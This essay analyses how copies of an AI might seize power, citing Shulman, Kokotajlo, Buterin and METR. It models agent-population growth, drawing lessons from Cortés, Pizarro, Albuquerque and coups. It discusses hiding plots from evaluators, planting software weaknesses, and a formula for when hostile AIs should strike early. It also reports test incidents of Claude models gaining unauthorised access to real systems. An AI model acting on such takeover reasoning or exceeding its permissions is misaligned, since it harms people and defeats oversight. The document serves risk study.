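Patel objects that people would surely not give one copy control of every robot. Shulman answers that AIs would have designed the robots' software and could have left weaknesses in all of it. This path also depends on people deciding to build robot armies. Shulman expects governments to take that risk mainly if they fear a rival will do it first.

The copies' main weakness on this path is that they must keep their secret for a long time under constant testing. During training, a model has to produce what its evaluators rate most highly, and they can ask it for evidence of plots or for plans to suppress an AI rebellion. Useful answers help to expose it, and if it gives poor ones, training pushes it towards better ones. Shulman says no human conspiracy has faced this difficulty. Patel mentions spies in the Manhattan Project, who could do good scientific work and still pass on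 secrets. The project's managers could not put a spy through thousands of staged temptations or examine the spy's brain, but developers can do something like both with a model, although their methods are imperfect.

Developers also have detailed records of what their models do, but their searches of those records may miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, because the first search had missed some transcripts. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, so they weren't trying to hide what they did, and copies that were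 trying to hide would be harder to find.

Shulman told Patel that he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at a quarter or a fifth, depending on the day. He didn't put it higher partly because plotting under such scrutiny would be difficult.

### When a group is large enough to grow

Copies that act early have to gain new agents faster than they lose existing ones. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use a model from ecology to study when that would happen. In their model, agents try to obtain computers to run more agents on, or to recruit AI systems already running. The group loses agents when their computing budgets run out, their logins expire or defenders shut them down.

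If every agent works alone, the number of agents, N, changes according to this equation:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here τ is the average length of an attempt, q is the probability that one agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents a success adds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in time τ. The group grows if q is greater than μ/κ. Whether it grows depends on each agent's ability rather than the group's size, because doubling the number of agents doubles both gains and losses.

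If the agents instead work together on one attempt, its probability of success, p(N), depends on how many they are:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

A joint success adds κN agents, as it might if every agent could use the same discovery. The group now grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. p(N) may be below that level for a small group but above it for a large group of identical agents. The number of agents at which gains and losses balance is the critical population size. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who helped show in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

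To work out p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work but solves only a constant fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. They assume that the useful work, C(N), is proportional to N, which requires agents to explore different branches and share what they find. This gives:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^−β

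Here p₀ is the success probability of a group of known size N₀, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Each doubling of the group multiplies its probability of failure by 2^−β. If useful work grows as N^α instead, αβ replaces β. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

Suppose that 10 agents succeed 5 per cent of the time, β is 0.1 and μ/κ is 0.2. These numbers are invented. The critical size is then 10 × (0.95/0.80)¹⁰, or about 56 agents. The table shows what happens at different sizes if κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1.

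| Agents | Chance of success | Expected gain per attempt | Expected loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.25 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 56 | 20% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 100 | 25% | 12 | 10 | +2 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 200 | 100 | +100 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 2,600 | 1,000 | +1,600 |

The critical size is very sensitive to the inputs. If defenders removed agents twice as fast, μ/κ would be 0.4 and the critical size would rise from 56 to about 990. It is just as sensitive to β, which Crawley and Tanaka estimated from OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. Their estimates were 0.025 to 0.069 for exploiting known software weaknesses and 0.113 to 0.328 for difficult web searches. The software estimates would put the critical size in the example between about 120 and 9,700. Each estimate rests on only three group sizes, and neither test measured whether agents could add more agents.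 We therefore don't know whether a critical size exists for current models.

The model also leaves out two things that would slow a real group down. It holds κ constant, so the agents never run short of computers to take over. In reality they would probably use up the easiest targets first, and the best models need scarce chips. Growth would stop as κ fell. The model also holds μ constant, so a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. But each extra agent could give the group away. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so during an attempt, the risk of exposure would be 5 per cent for 56 agents and 63 per cent for 1,000. Defenders who found the group might remove most of it at once by fixing the weakness that all its agents relied on.

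The difficulty of coordinating agents could also limit a group's growth. In a version of the model where crowding eventually reduces useful work, one example group grows only if it has between 761 and 2,610 agents. But a larger group could avoid the upper limit by leaving some agents idle or splitting up.

Despite these gaps, the model is a good reason not to rely on tests of small groups. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents on one problem, but its published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions and measure how success changes. Developers would have to repeat this for each new AI model, because the critical size is smaller for more capable agents.

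### Finding the servers and switching them off

People could respond to a takeover attempt by switching off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this threat would make things harder for the copies, since most servers are in a few areas that people could disconnect or attack. But he expects the copies to secure a headquarters before their aims become clear. They might spread across several sites or hide on a company's servers while appearing to do its work. They might also become dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack them, as governments do with many small countries.

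A million agents could run in one large data centre. At Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, they would need about 240 racks of 72 chips. But somebody would have to buy the chips, supply the electricity and replace broken parts. All of this leaves traces, and the copies would depend on people for this work until they had capable robots.

Most of Karnofsky's replies depend on the copies having already overcome their early weakness. They can't deter an attack until they have a credible threat, and they can't shelter in a friendly country until its government has agreed. Until then, switching them off is a strong defence if people notice the danger and are willing to act. People may become less willing to do so as AI spreads. Stopping a test does little harm, but a country that used one model to run its hospitals, payments and power grid would do itself great harm by stopping every copy.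 It might wait for better evidence, which might never come if the copies had already taken control of the monitoring software.

### Defenders with AI of their own

Defenders could also use AI, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the darker ending of the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that this ending gives the attacker extraordinary technology while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and ageing by 2029.

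He thinks that cleaner air, instant tests and stronger immune defences could together reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20. Developers could use AI to find security weaknesses in their programs before release, and people could have AI on their own devices to warn them of manipulation. These defences don't have to guarantee victory, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of even partly failing.

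Buterin says these defences would work only if the leading AI does not control all local security forces, cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. He believes people can still bring about these conditions, partly by keeping any one developer from getting far ahead.

Replies to Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) on the forum LessWrong mostly question whether the defenders' AI would be loyal. In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal before the leading systems take control. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, adds that the best AIs would be allied with one another and would design the defences, so they could leave out anything that threatened their plans or design it badly.

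Tom Davidson, the researcher who estimated how many copies of GPT-5 could run at once, doubts that they would get away with this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 best ideas for defence, ask human experts separately, and become suspicious if the AI had missed something important. Kokotajlo replies that experts already think AI companies neglect important reforms, yet few people treat this as proof of bad intentions. An AI could fund many useful projects and neglect the crucial ones without enough people concluding that it was hostile. Davidson's test would be most useful if a company's staff already distrusted their AI, but in the scenario the company's leaders trust it.

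The participants also disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that loyal AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month lag would matter less, because taking over and building physical infrastructure would both take years. Having several companies at a similar stage of AI development would not help if all their AIs were hostile. Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, expects hostile AIs to cooperate against people and divide the gains. A second commenter suggests that one of these AIs might get a better deal by siding with humanity, but a third replies that people would have no way to enforce such a deal.

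Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, and Kokotajlo agrees that any particular attack could fail against a loyal AI that had prepared for it. Defenders therefore need at least one loyal AI that is not far behind, and enough time to put its defences in place. Having many AI companies doesn't ensure this, because they may train their models in similar ways and make the same mistakes.

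### Whether people could resist like guerrillas

Patel also cites guerrilla wars. The Taliban and the Vietcong had far worse weapons than the United States and suffered greater losses, yet they outlasted it. People might similarly resist an AI that had defeated their armies.

Shulman replies that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position but couldn't, within their legal and ethical limits, suppress resistance among the population. He thinks AI would be especially good at suppressing it. Copies could listen through billions of phones, watch through cameras and satellites, and follow each person, which no occupying army has had enough staff to do. Patel adds that an occupier usually wants to keep the population alive because much of a country's value lies in its people, whereas an AI might not care.

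This is a strong reply if the AI already controls the territory and the machines that enforce its orders. It is much weaker before then, when the copies still need people to run power stations and repair equipment. Workers who refused or sabotaged that work could do more damage than fighters in the hills. Copies that acted early would themselves be the weaker side, scattered and hidden like guerrillas. But unlike guerrillas, who can live among people who feed and shelter them, the copies would need electricity and advanced chips.

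### How close current models are

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour their developer did not intend. METR published a review of this claim in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

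Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in public releases were off. The runs are evidence that the model would break rules to complete a task, but not that it wanted power or could have kept it.

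If limited capability is the main protection, that protection weakens as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

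On the same day, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had far more access than for its October review. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the acceleration, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

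## Conquests by small expeditions: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

The Spaniards and Portuguese who attacked Mexico, Peru and the ports of the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century started from a weak position, as copies of an AI would if they acted early. They were few, had no secure base nearby, and relied on people who could have stopped them. Yet within a few years they brought down two empires and took some of the richest ports in Asia. When Kokotajlo used these conquests as evidence about AI, he relied on Wikipedia and asked readers who knew more to correct him. His numbers are mostly sound, but historians describe some of the events differently, and many disagree with him about why the expeditions won.

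### The three campaigns

Hernán Cortés reached the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, fewer than twenty horses and a few cannon. He had sailed against the orders of the Spanish governor of Cuba. The Aztec empire, which lay inland, had several million people by Kokotajlo's account and 27 million according to *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (Scammell, 1980). On the way to its capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans and then allied with them. Tlaxcala was an independent state and an old enemy of the Aztecs, though Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking of rebelling. The emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into the capital, where they took him hostage and ruled through him for several months.

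In the spring of 1520, the governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated it in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. While he was away, the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the fighting, and that summer the Spaniards fled by night with heavy losses. The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed them but took them in. When Cortés attacked the capital again in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The city fell in August. The army sizes are very rough because they come from accounts by people who had reasons to exaggerate.

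Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but it had just been through an epidemic and a civil war between two sons of the dead emperor. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who said he came in peace. The Spaniards ambushed him, killed his unarmed attendants and held him prisoner for months, while his subjects kept obeying his orders. In 1533 they killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with help from some Inca generals. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled three years later. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco. The Spaniards then fought a civil war among themselves and didn't capture the last Inca stronghold until 1572.

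Afonso de Albuquerque served the king of Portugal, who wanted to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the ocean's most important ports. In 1507, Albuquerque took Muscat, in Oman, with about 500 men and six ships. He captured Goa, on the west coast of India, early in 1510, lost it within months and recaptured it in November with 1,680 Portuguese. In 1511, he took Malacca, which controlled the strait between India and China, with 1,500 Portuguese and 800 Chinese and Indian auxiliaries against about 20,000 defenders. In March 1513, he attacked Aden with 1,700 Portuguese and 800 Indian soldiers but failed to take it, which left the entrance to the Red Sea outside Portuguese control. The king's plan was therefore incomplete, although Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed it by 1513.

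### Kokotajlo's four lessons

Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even when it has a tiny share of the world's resources, only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, very little knowledge of the region, and serious quarrels among its own members.

The claim about resources fits Cortés best. He landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, and the reinforcements he got from the governor had been sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo treats all three conquests as victories of "non-state entities" over states, but that describes Albuquerque poorly, since he was the king's governor in India from 1509. His ships belonged to a navy that *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution* (Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus) describes as permanent, partly owned by the state and pioneering for its time.

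Cortés also knew the least of the three. He had heard rumours of a rich empire and had to learn about its politics as he went, through interpreters such as Malintzin, an enslaved young woman. Pizarro and Albuquerque knew more but still had to learn on the spot who held power and who hated whom.

The Europeans quarrelled among themselves. Albuquerque fought Portuguese traitors and took Malacca against a rival commander's orders, and Pizarro's men fought one another while the Incas were still resisting. Kokotajlo wonders why the local rulers didn't exploit these divisions as skilfully as the Europeans exploited divisions among the locals. He suspects the Europeans were united in the ways that mattered. In Peru, for example, both sides in the Spanish civil war wanted Spaniards to rule the country, so the Incas would have gained little from a victory by either.

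Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks came from experience. He imagines that Cortés gave all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did. If he is right, equipment can't be the whole explanation. But the warriors also couldn't have claimed, as Cortés did, to speak for a powerful foreign king, and Kokotajlo admits that this claim may have been crucial in getting Cortés an audience.

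The table compares five explanations across the three cases.

| Explanation | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better weapons | Horses, steel, cannon, ships on the lake | Horses and steel | Ships, armour and cannon, but opponents had guns too |
| Disease | Smallpox from 1520, after the first alliances | An epidemic before Pizarro arrived | No advantage |
| Civil war or rivalry | Tlaxcala and many subject cities opposed the Aztecs | A war of succession had just ended | Rivalries between and within states |
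| Local soldiers | About 99 per cent of the final army | Few at the ambush, thousands later | Auxiliaries at Goa, Malacca and Aden |
| Experience | Earlier conquests in the Caribbean | Cortés's example | Nearly a century of taking African ports |

### Weapons and experience

Kokotajlo later read a long history of the Spanish conquests, writing down his expectations beforehand and scoring them afterwards in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He had expected steel armour to be the most important Spanish technology, but ended up ranking horses first and handguns near the bottom. He also came to think that ships might belong higher on the list. Tenochtitlan stood in a lake, and a shipbuilder in the expedition organised the construction of a small fleet there, without which Cortés might not have won.

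The Spaniards still came close to annihilation several times. In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo points out that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Most of their useful equipment was ancient by European standards, since Roman armies had cavalry, iron weapons and disciplined formations. It worked in America largely because nobody there had fought against it before.

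That advantage shrank as people got used to it. Dyck (2024), reviewing eight books about the conquests in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, cites the historian R. Alan Covey's examples of Incas capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. These examples are the closest historical match to Kokotajlo's thought experiment. The Incas still lost, which slightly supports him, but they had far less of the equipment than he imagines and had to learn to use it during a war.

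In the Indian Ocean, the Europeans' opponents had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than Albuquerque. Historians disagree about how much European weapons mattered there. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) set out the "military revolution" thesis that a military and naval advantage often made expansion both possible and profitable. They regard the artillery fortress as the one European asset that proved useful everywhere. But Carvalhal and his co-authors date the first walls of this type in Portuguese Asia to 1546–47, three decades after Albuquerque's death, so the design can't explain his victories, although he did build forts. Cannon-armed ships are a more likely explanation, since the Portuguese were firing broadsides from early in the sixteenth century.

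Experience of earlier conquests helped in all three cases. In one of his scored predictions, Kokotajlo said with 90 per cent confidence that Pizarro had modelled his strategy on Cortés's. He found that Pizarro had even interviewed Cortés beforehand. The Incas had heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico. They let Pizarro past their forts, came to the meeting unarmed and continued to obey an emperor whose captors were plainly playing for time. A ruler who had known what happened to Moctezuma would probably have kept his distance, although these mistakes are easier to see in hindsight and European kings fell into ambushes too. When an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force Japan open, Dutch traders had already warned the Japanese government of the expedition, and the man in charge stayed well away from the visitors.

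Kokotajlo was less sure about the Aztecs. He had expected them to be poorly informed, but found that their intelligence about Cortés was extremely good from the moment he entered their territory. They were slower to learn how to fight him. For instance, they never quite mastered pikes against cavalry. Kokotajlo thinks mastering them might have done more than anything else to stop the Spaniards.

### How much smallpox explains

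Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI risk, thinks Kokotajlo left out the main cause. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, measles and other diseases that American peoples had never been exposed to. Barnett argues that these diseases destroyed the two empires, and that Spanish strategy and technology mattered relatively little. He points to Africa, where Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. Africans already had immunity to those diseases, and malaria killed Europeans there.

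The dates support Barnett on Peru but count against him on Mexico. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, probably with the force that came to arrest Cortés, and struck Tenochtitlan that autumn, after the Aztecs had driven the Spaniards out. It killed the new emperor and weakened the city before the final siege. But it can't explain how Cortés won over the Tlaxcalans or captured Moctezuma, because he did both in 1519. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir in the 1520s, which led to the civil war that had just ended when Pizarro arrived. Most accounts call the epidemic smallpox, though some historians doubt the diagnosis. People around the Indian Ocean had lived with smallpox for centuries, so it gave the Portuguese no advantage.

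Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had succeeded without help from disease. He also argued that even if disease had reduced an empire's strength by 90 per cent, and a small force could not have won otherwise, the lesson would be that such a force can defeat an opponent 1,000 times its size rather than 10,000 times, which would still be remarkable. Barnett objected that a society that has lost 90 per cent of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses, many survivors are sick or blind, and nobody tends the crops. He also thought Albuquerque's case was too different to be useful, because the Portuguese took ports rather than whole civilisations.

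They never settled how much a society's strength falls when its population does. Kokotajlo thought the population losses by the time of the conquests were closer to 50 than to 90 per cent. He compared them with the losses from the Black Death, after which, as far as he knew, no small band of adventurers had taken over a European kingdom. But Europe in the 1340s had no visitors immune to the plague, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disease on an invasion.

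Kokotajlo nevertheless added a caveat to his conclusion, that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat, saying that he had read three giant history books and that his original claims were correct. One of them was William Prescott's nineteenth-century history, which Kokotajlo had used for his predictions. A commenter warned him that such an old book was a poor guide and recommended recent ones. Dyck also wants historians to escape Prescott's influence, because Prescott's books centre on great men and present the Spaniards as superior. Someone who learned about the conquest from Prescott would probably overrate the Spaniards' cunning.

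The withdrawal is reasonable for Mexico, but not for Peru. Kokotajlo gives Cortés more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without disease, and possibly more than 50 per cent. Since he claims only that such conquests occasionally succeed, even 10 per cent would be enough to support it. For Peru, he accepts that disease started the civil war, and we don't know how 168 men would have fared against a united empire. Barnett thought that the caveat made the whole claim trivial, because anybody can conquer a society that has already collapsed. That seems too harsh, because wars and disputed successions are common, and a conclusion limited to such times would still help people judge when a takeover attempt is most dangerous.

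### What the local allies wanted

If Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault on Tenochtitlan are about right, between 98.8 and 99.5 per cent of the attackers came from Mexico. That makes it odd to ask how a few Spaniards beat an empire, a question Dyck calls misleading and says scholars have asked for most of five centuries. The historians he reviews ask instead why so many different groups fought on the same side.

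Stefan Rinke argues that the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans found the Spaniards useful for their own political goals. He treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region, some of whom lived better for a time afterwards than they had under the Aztecs. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* did much to change how historians see these events. He now criticises his own use of the phrase "native allies" because it puts the Spaniards at the centre, although many local leaders forged the alliances themselves. Camilla Townsend, who works with records in the Aztecs' own language, rejects the old story that the Aztecs took the newcomers for gods. She gives weapons more weight than some of her colleagues do, but argues that the Aztecs quickly grasped the gap in technology and responded to it sensibly.

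The political scientist J. C. Sharman extends the argument to the rest of the world. In *Myths of military revolution*, he argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the features of the military revolution in Europe, such as massive armies, and relied on tiny forces instead. He thinks Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful states they could not beat. According to the publisher's summary, quoted by the London Review Bookshop, his book *Empires of the Weak* also cites disease in the Americas and a supremacy at sea that Europeans gained "by default", because rulers in Asia cared mostly about land.

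Albuquerque's career supports part of this. Scammell calls him typical of European commanders who exploited local conflicts, and reports that at Goa he took musicians, dancing girls, mercenaries and war elephants into his service. Only about a quarter of his force in the first attack on Goa was Portuguese, but at Malacca and Aden the share was roughly two thirds. The indifference of land empires may explain why nobody powerful came to Malacca's rescue, but not how 2,300 men defeated 20,000 in a trading city that had thousands of guns. Sharman seems right about Mexico and about the limits of Portuguese power in Asia, but he probably underrates ships and gunnery.

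One could fairly say that Tlaxcala and its neighbours conquered Tenochtitlan in August 1521 with Spanish help. But the Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and came to rule them too. The allies had wanted to be rid of the Aztecs but had no common plan for what came next, and the Spaniards were the only partner they all shared. More settlers kept arriving by sea, while epidemics kept killing the local population. The Tlaxcalans did keep some privileges under Spanish rule.

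Spanish control also took much longer to establish than the famous dates suggest. Restall calls the belief that the conquest was soon finished the "myth of completion", since it was still unfinished at the end of the sixteenth century. A commenter argued to Kokotajlo that the Spaniards hadn't really conquered these regions, at least not as Germany conquered Poland in 1939. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is when the conquered lose their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come a century later. This is a sensible test for AI too, because people could lose the ability to stop a group of copies long before the copies governed anything. But that moment is hard to identify. In Peru it can't have been the ambush of 1532, because Manco Inca came close to success four years later.

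### Growing by alliance

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a "diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey. A would-be ruler doesn't have to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals may become allies too. Kokotajlo says the conqueror has to offer a better "Schelling point" than the other claimants. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to make it too. A minor ruler who thinks everybody else is about to join Cortés has a strong reason to join him as well.

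Some simple arithmetic shows why a moderate advantage could be enough. Suppose that an expedition starts with 500 men and doubles its army with every victory. After eight victories it has:

500 × 2⁸ = 128,000

If an invading force doubles in size with each victory, it might need to win eight battles in a row to conquer an empire. With an even chance in each battle, and one defeat ending the campaign, it wins all eight only 0.4 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance in each battle, it succeeds 43 per cent of the time. An opponent twice as large requires only one more victory, so the size of the empire matters much less than the chance of winning each battle. These numbers are invented, and real campaigns are less regular. Cortés survived a disastrous defeat because the Tlaxcalans stood by him, while other cities joined him and then left. But the example shows how a force could take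 over a society thousands of times its size without being thousands of times stronger than any opponent it met.

The idea depends on conquered people adding to the conqueror's strength. One participant in the discussion after the talk doubted this, because troops have to stay behind to hold each new region. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés sent local armies against neighbouring peoples as soon as the Aztecs had fallen. The books in Dyck's review support him. Men from Tlaxcala and other cities fought in the invasion of Guatemala, which began in 1523. Some of them came from Tenochtitlan, which the Spaniards had destroyed two years earlier.

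Guatemala also shows how such growth can stall. The Kaqchikels, a Maya people, helped the Spaniards against their neighbours, then rose against them twice. The participant who had doubted Kokotajlo asked why no empire has covered the world if each conquest makes the next easier. Kokotajlo answered that messages take longer to cross a bigger empire, and that its people become less united as their enemies become weaker and more distant. Message delays would hardly affect copies of an AI, but the copies might well become less united.

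### Rivals and the reward for striking early

Cortés was in a hurry because another Spaniard might have taken the wealth and glory if he had waited for a larger force. James Miller, an economist who writes about AI risk, thinks that competing AIs could face the same pressure. If several groups of AIs are becoming more powerful and each hopes to rule eventually, the first to move can seize important but lightly defended resources, such as data centres. A group that waits will be stronger when it fights people, but another group may strike first.

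Miller's argument can be written as a comparison. Let p₁ be a group's chance of success if it strikes now, p₂ its chance if it waits, and q the probability that a rival strikes first and wins. If the group cares only about ruling, it should strike now when:

p₁ > (1 − q)p₂

If the group has a 20 per cent chance of success now and a 60 per cent chance later, it should wait unless the risk from its rivals exceeds two thirds. If its chance now were 50 per cent, it should strike if that risk exceeded one sixth.

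Rivalry would therefore make attempts come sooner, and more of them would fail. This gives Miller some hope, because the Aztecs could have defeated Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, and people might defeat the first AIs that tried. He also warns that a group that needed people's help to win quickly might use terror to get it, which a group that could win easily would have no reason to do.

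The reasoning assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as failing. Groups that expected to share power could be patient, and AIs may be better at making deals to share it than sixteenth-century adventurers were. Driving off the first attack also may not be enough, because an AI that failed might find a protector. The Aztecs drove off the Spanish in 1520, but the survivors retreated to their allies in Tlaxcala and came back within a year.

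### What carries over to AI copies

Recruiting factions is probably the method that carries over best to AI copies. The copies would need partners who already wanted to defeat somebody else and who thought they were the ones using the copies, but they would not have to persuade a whole society to accept their rule. The historians' work on the Tlaxcalans suggests watching both the AI and the groups that might want its help, such as a government losing a war or a company falling behind its competitors.

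Copies would not need wholly new weapons either. Kokotajlo thinks better software might be enough, for instance to fly drones, break into computers or write propaganda. When someone asked him at his talk for a modern counterpart to steel armour, he suggested a rifle that fires only when it calculates that the bullet will hit.

Copies would also learn quickly, and they would start out knowing far more than Cortés did about the people they were dealing with, because they have read an enormous amount about them. But they would lack practice, and Kokotajlo only suggests that greater intelligence might make up for it. Spaniards learned from one conquest to the next, and copies could pass on lessons much faster. However, people can also learn between attempts, and they are far more likely to hear of a failed attempt than the Incas were to hear about the conquest of Mexico.

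A commenter on the talk, drawing on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, stressed that the conquerors did things outside their opponents' frame of reference, such as inviting an emperor to a meeting and kidnapping him. Another commenter replied that the Incas understood deception but had less experience of strangers. People have spent decades imagining how an AI might deceive them, so they are better prepared than the Incas in this respect. They may still be unprepared for the specific trick an AI uses, especially if it has worked reliably for years.

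Other parts of the comparison fail. Because Cortés's men had bodies, they could guard Moctezuma, and they impressed the Tlaxcalans by surviving battles against them. AI copies would have to prove their value as allies in some other way, perhaps with money or stolen secrets. People could also switch off the copies, which was not possible with the Spaniards.

The Spaniards did not plan the epidemics that helped them, and an AI could not count on similar luck. Barnett thinks the real lesson of the conquests is that an AI, being immune, might deliberately create a pandemic. But AI copies that did this early on would kill people they still depended on.

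The conquerors also had the backing of a state, even when they disobeyed it. Spain kept sending settlers, horses and ships, and its king eventually recognised what Cortés had taken. AI copies would have such backing only if a government or a company gave it to them, and their takeover would then look more like a seizure of power from within than a foreign conquest.

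## Coups and revolutions: how a few people take over a state

A small group inside a state can overthrow its government because it only needs most of the armed forces to stand aside. Even a much larger army doesn't protect the government if its commanders wait to see who wins. According to *AI-enabled coups*, plotters have succeeded with a few battalions, or a few thousand soldiers at most, when they could keep other troops from intervening.

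### Why officers back the likely winner

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reviews *Seizing Power* (2014), in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup tend to join the side they expect to win. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said they did this for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with it. Rebels and loyalists want to rule the same country, so they rarely risk ruining it in a civil war, and the losing side usually gives up. Singh rejects the earlier views that a coup is a battle, which the more competent side wins, or a kind of election, in which officers back the side they agree with.

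Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of such a game, in which everyone has an incentive to do what the others do and so acts on beliefs about what they will do. Officers can rarely tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses the danger of choosing the wrong side.

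An example with invented numbers shows why many officers stand aside. The table gives an officer's loss from each choice.

| Officer's choice | If the coup succeeds | If the coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 0 | 9 |
| Stand aside | 1 | 1 |
| Resist | 9 | 0 |

If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, the expected loss is 9(1 − p) from joining, 9p from resisting and 1 from standing aside. Joining is the best choice only if p is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent, and resisting only if p is below 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Between those values, the officer does best to stand aside. So to keep most of the army from resisting, the plotters only have to convince officers that the coup has more than an 11 per cent chance of success.

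Each officer's estimate depends on what the others seem to be doing, so a false report can become true if officers believe it and stop resisting. This is why plotters seize radio and television stations. Singh argues that they should use the broadcast to announce that the army has already joined them, rather than to justify themselves.

Singh also argues that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders have higher rank. Generals, who usually lead coups from the top, have the connections and influence to persuade other officers that the outcome is settled. Majors and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Enlisted soldiers and officers ranked captain or below lead coups from the bottom.

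*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports a large gap of this kind in 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. It sorts the leaders by political position rather than strictly by rank. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and junta members, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts. All other officers, most of them from the middle and lower ranks, succeeded in 29 per cent. Gamal Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian colonel, counts as outside the political elite in the 1952 coup but as part of it in the 1954 coup, because by then he sat in the junta.

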